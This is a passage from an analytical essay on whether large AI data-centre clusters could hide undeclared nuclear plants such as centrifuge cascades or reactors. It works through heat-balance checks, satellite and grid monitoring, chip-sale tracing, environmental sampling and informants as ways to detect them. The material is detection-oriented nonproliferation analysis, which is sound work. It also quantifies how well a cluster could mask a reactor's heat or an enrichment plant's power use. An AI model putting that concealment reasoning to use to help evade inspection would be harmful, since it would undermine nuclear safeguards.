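H is the heat in megawatts, F the flow in cubic metres a second and ΔT the water's temperature rise in °C. A 300 MW cluster that warms its cooling water by 10 °C needs a flow of about 7 cubic metres a second. Adding the heat of a 30 MWt reactor at the same flow raises the warming to 11 °C. A 1,000 MW cluster with the same 10 °C warming needs 24 cubic metres a second, and the reactor adds only 0.3 °C, so detecting it takes accurate thermometers.

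A single reading would not prove much, since a flow meter that reads a few per cent high produces a similar surplus. Readings at different loads are more useful, and an AI cluster's load varies in normal operation as training jobs start, stop and fail. The table shows what an inspector would find as a cluster's load falls.

| Electricity in | Heat out, cluster alone | Cluster alone, flow meter reading 5% high | Cluster with a 30 MWt reactor |
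|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 300 MW | 315 MW | 330 MW |
| 200 MW | 200 MW | 210 MW | 230 MW |
| 100 MW | 100 MW | 105 MW | 130 MW |

When the cluster's load falls, a surplus caused by a faulty meter shrinks with it, but a surplus from the reactor stays at 30 MW. A thermometer with a constant error could also produce a steady surplus if the water flow never changed, and inspectors could check for that by swapping the two thermometers. The clearest case would be a cluster that lost its grid connection. Its cooling water should soon return to river temperature, unless a reactor that was running or had just shut down was still warming it.

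Heat that leaves by evaporation is harder to account for. At Zhang and von Hippel's rate, a 300 MW site with wet towers evaporates up to 10,000 tonnes of water a day, and the reactor would add 1,000. But the share of heat that leaves by evaporation varies with the weather. By their figures, a kilogram of air that enters a tower at 20 °C and leaves 10 °C warmer carries off 10 kilojoules as warmth and 28 as water vapour, so evaporation removes about three-quarters of the heat. If a dry spell raised that share from 74 to 80 per cent, water use would rise by 8 per cent with no reactor on the site. It is better to measure the water in the pipes before it reaches the towers, or before it reaches dry coolers, which release their heat into the air through hundreds or thousands of fans.

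On-site generators make the calculation harder, because their power may never pass through a utility's meter and they add waste heat. The inspector would then need readings from the generators' terminals. Paducah's planned 2 GW gas-fired plant will be connected to the grid, so the utility should have the figures there.

The comparison mostly fails from outside the fence. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment are far too rough to detect a surplus of 3 or 10 per cent. The equipment also indicates only how much heat a site could release, which can exceed what it does release because operators install spare units. An outsider could do better where a cluster discharges warm water into a public river and the utility discloses the cluster's electricity bills. Otherwise an inspector needs access to the site, and one who can enter the cooling plant is already close to finding the reactor building.

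Surplus heat would be expected at a site with a declared reactor. Power Technology's *Deep Atomic eyes AI nuclear hubs* (2026) describes a plan for a 60 MW reactor that would supply electricity and cooling to data centres, with a first site proposed at Idaho National Laboratory. An inspector at such a site would care more about how often the reactor stopped, since Zhang and von Hippel point out that frequent shutdowns would raise suspicion. Satellites could observe these shutdowns as breaks in the vapour from the cooling towers.

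### Whether the cover is worth anything

A centrifuge plant doesn't need an AI cluster to hide it. Kemp wrote in 2014 that the properties of centrifuges make finding a secret programme "enormously difficult". Koopmanschap and Barten note that millions of customers have loads of about 100 kW, and cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. A state that put its centrifuges beside an AI cluster would be moving them from among those millions of customers to a group of about a thousand sites that satellite analysts already watch.

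A cluster would be more useful as cover for plants that use more electricity. By the arithmetic above, a gigawatt cluster could hide the power use of a diffusion plant or a small calutron plant almost completely. But a state choosing a method now has little reason to prefer either to centrifuges, which are easier to hide. Only for a reactor might a cluster offer something new, because it would explain a large cooling system beside a river. Even then, analysts could compare the heat the site released with the electricity it drew, which they could not do at al-Kibar because the site used hardly any electricity.

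AI data centres may offer cover more by making a building's appearance a weaker clue than by masking its power use. In the earlier example, seeing transformers and coolers arranged as they typically are at an enrichment plant raised the probability that a suspected building was one from 50 to 91 per cent. If the data-centre boom made that arrangement three times as common at innocent buildings, the probability would rise only to 77 per cent. The clue was already weak for a building picked at random, and the chance that such a building with this arrangement was an enrichment plant would fall from one in 2,000 to about one in 6,000.

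Data centre owners also have ordinary commercial reasons to post guards and to refuse to discuss power consumption. If Iraq had called building 80 at Tuwaitha a computing centre instead of a physics laboratory, its power and cooling would have looked less odd, and inspectors would have had to ask to see the computers to check this.

This argument is sound, but it applies mainly where a data centre is a believable explanation, which excludes closed nuclear centres such as Yongbyon. A sham data centre also needs chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Investigators could therefore check whether some 200,000 chips had been sold for a claimed 300 MW cluster, but they could not make a similar check on a claimed machine shop.

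The usual argument against the idea that an AI cluster could hide a nuclear plant is that large clusters attract attention from satellite analysts and grid companies. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls data centres "costly to conceal" and describes the Iranian drone attacks that damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site for its role in American military and intelligence operations. A government that wanted its nuclear plant to survive a war would have to weigh the risk that a data centre used as cover would itself be attacked.

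Most of this attention, however, comes from outside the buildings. A satellite analyst counting fans and a utility reading the main meter would both miss centrifuges drawing 100 kW indoors. Only people inside the buildings would be likely to find them, so this reply depends heavily on an AI agreement with inspections, which does not exist yet.

If governments did sign an agreement on AI, the inspectors' powers would matter more than their instruments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose checks modelled on the IAEA's to confirm that builders have not left hidden rooms for undeclared chips. An inspector looking for such rooms would find a centrifuge cascade as easily as a rack of servers. But an agreement that covered only the halls with chips would repeat the weakness of the IAEA's routine visits to Tuwaitha.

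### What the cluster would not cover

An AI cluster's power use would not hide the uranium processing that a secret enrichment plant depends on. To enrich enough uranium for one bomb, centrifuges need about seven tonnes of uranium hexafluoride gas, which a conversion plant has to make from natural uranium. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed looking for the conversion plant instead of the centrifuges, by sampling the air over a wide area for particles that form when the gas escapes. He had little data, so he could only roughly estimate a small plant's emissions. The method would also miss a state that already had a stock of enriched gas, as Iran did in 2025. A reactor would need a reprocessing plant and far more uranium, such as the 55 tonnes of fuel rods in Syria.

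Environmental sampling would work better at a shared site than in a search of a whole country. Centrifuge plants leak so little gas that Wood, Glaser and Kemp put the limit of detection at a few kilometres, which is too short to find a plant whose location is unknown. An inspector counting chips at a shared site is already within that range and can wipe a surface for a sample.

A sample from a data centre would also be easier to interpret than one from a declared enrichment plant. *Unattended Environmental Sampling and Laser-based Enrichment Assay* (Anheier and Bushaw, 2010) describes an instrument that collects particles from the air of such a plant and measures their isotopes with lasers. It must distinguish weapon-grade uranium from the reactor-grade material that the plant is allowed to make. In a data centre, enriched uranium of any grade would need explaining, though a little natural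 uranium could come from concrete and soil. Particles can also travel beyond the site where they originate. Wood, Glaser and Kemp mention reports that traces of highly enriched uranium had turned up on documents from North Korea two years before the country showed visitors an enrichment plant.

A data centre and a centrifuge plant need only some of the same equipment. A cluster's owner can order transformers, chillers, pumps and generators by the hundred without surprising anyone. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges* lists goods that the owner would struggle to justify, such as maraging steel, special bearings and oils, precision machine tools and nickel-alloy parts for handling uranium hexafluoride. A determined country may not have to import these goods, however, which weakens them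 as evidence. Kemp argued in 2014 that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

The remaining clue is people who might notice the plant or talk about it. Kemp's one-bomb plant needs only a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, a small group among the 600 permanent staff and 8,000 construction workers expected at Paducah. A cluster also brings in contractors, chip suppliers and engineers from the power company, who might wonder about a hall they were never allowed to enter. They could still guess its purpose wrongly, as the builders of Tarmiya did. An informant can also take a long time to come forward. Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret for about 15 years when an opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002.
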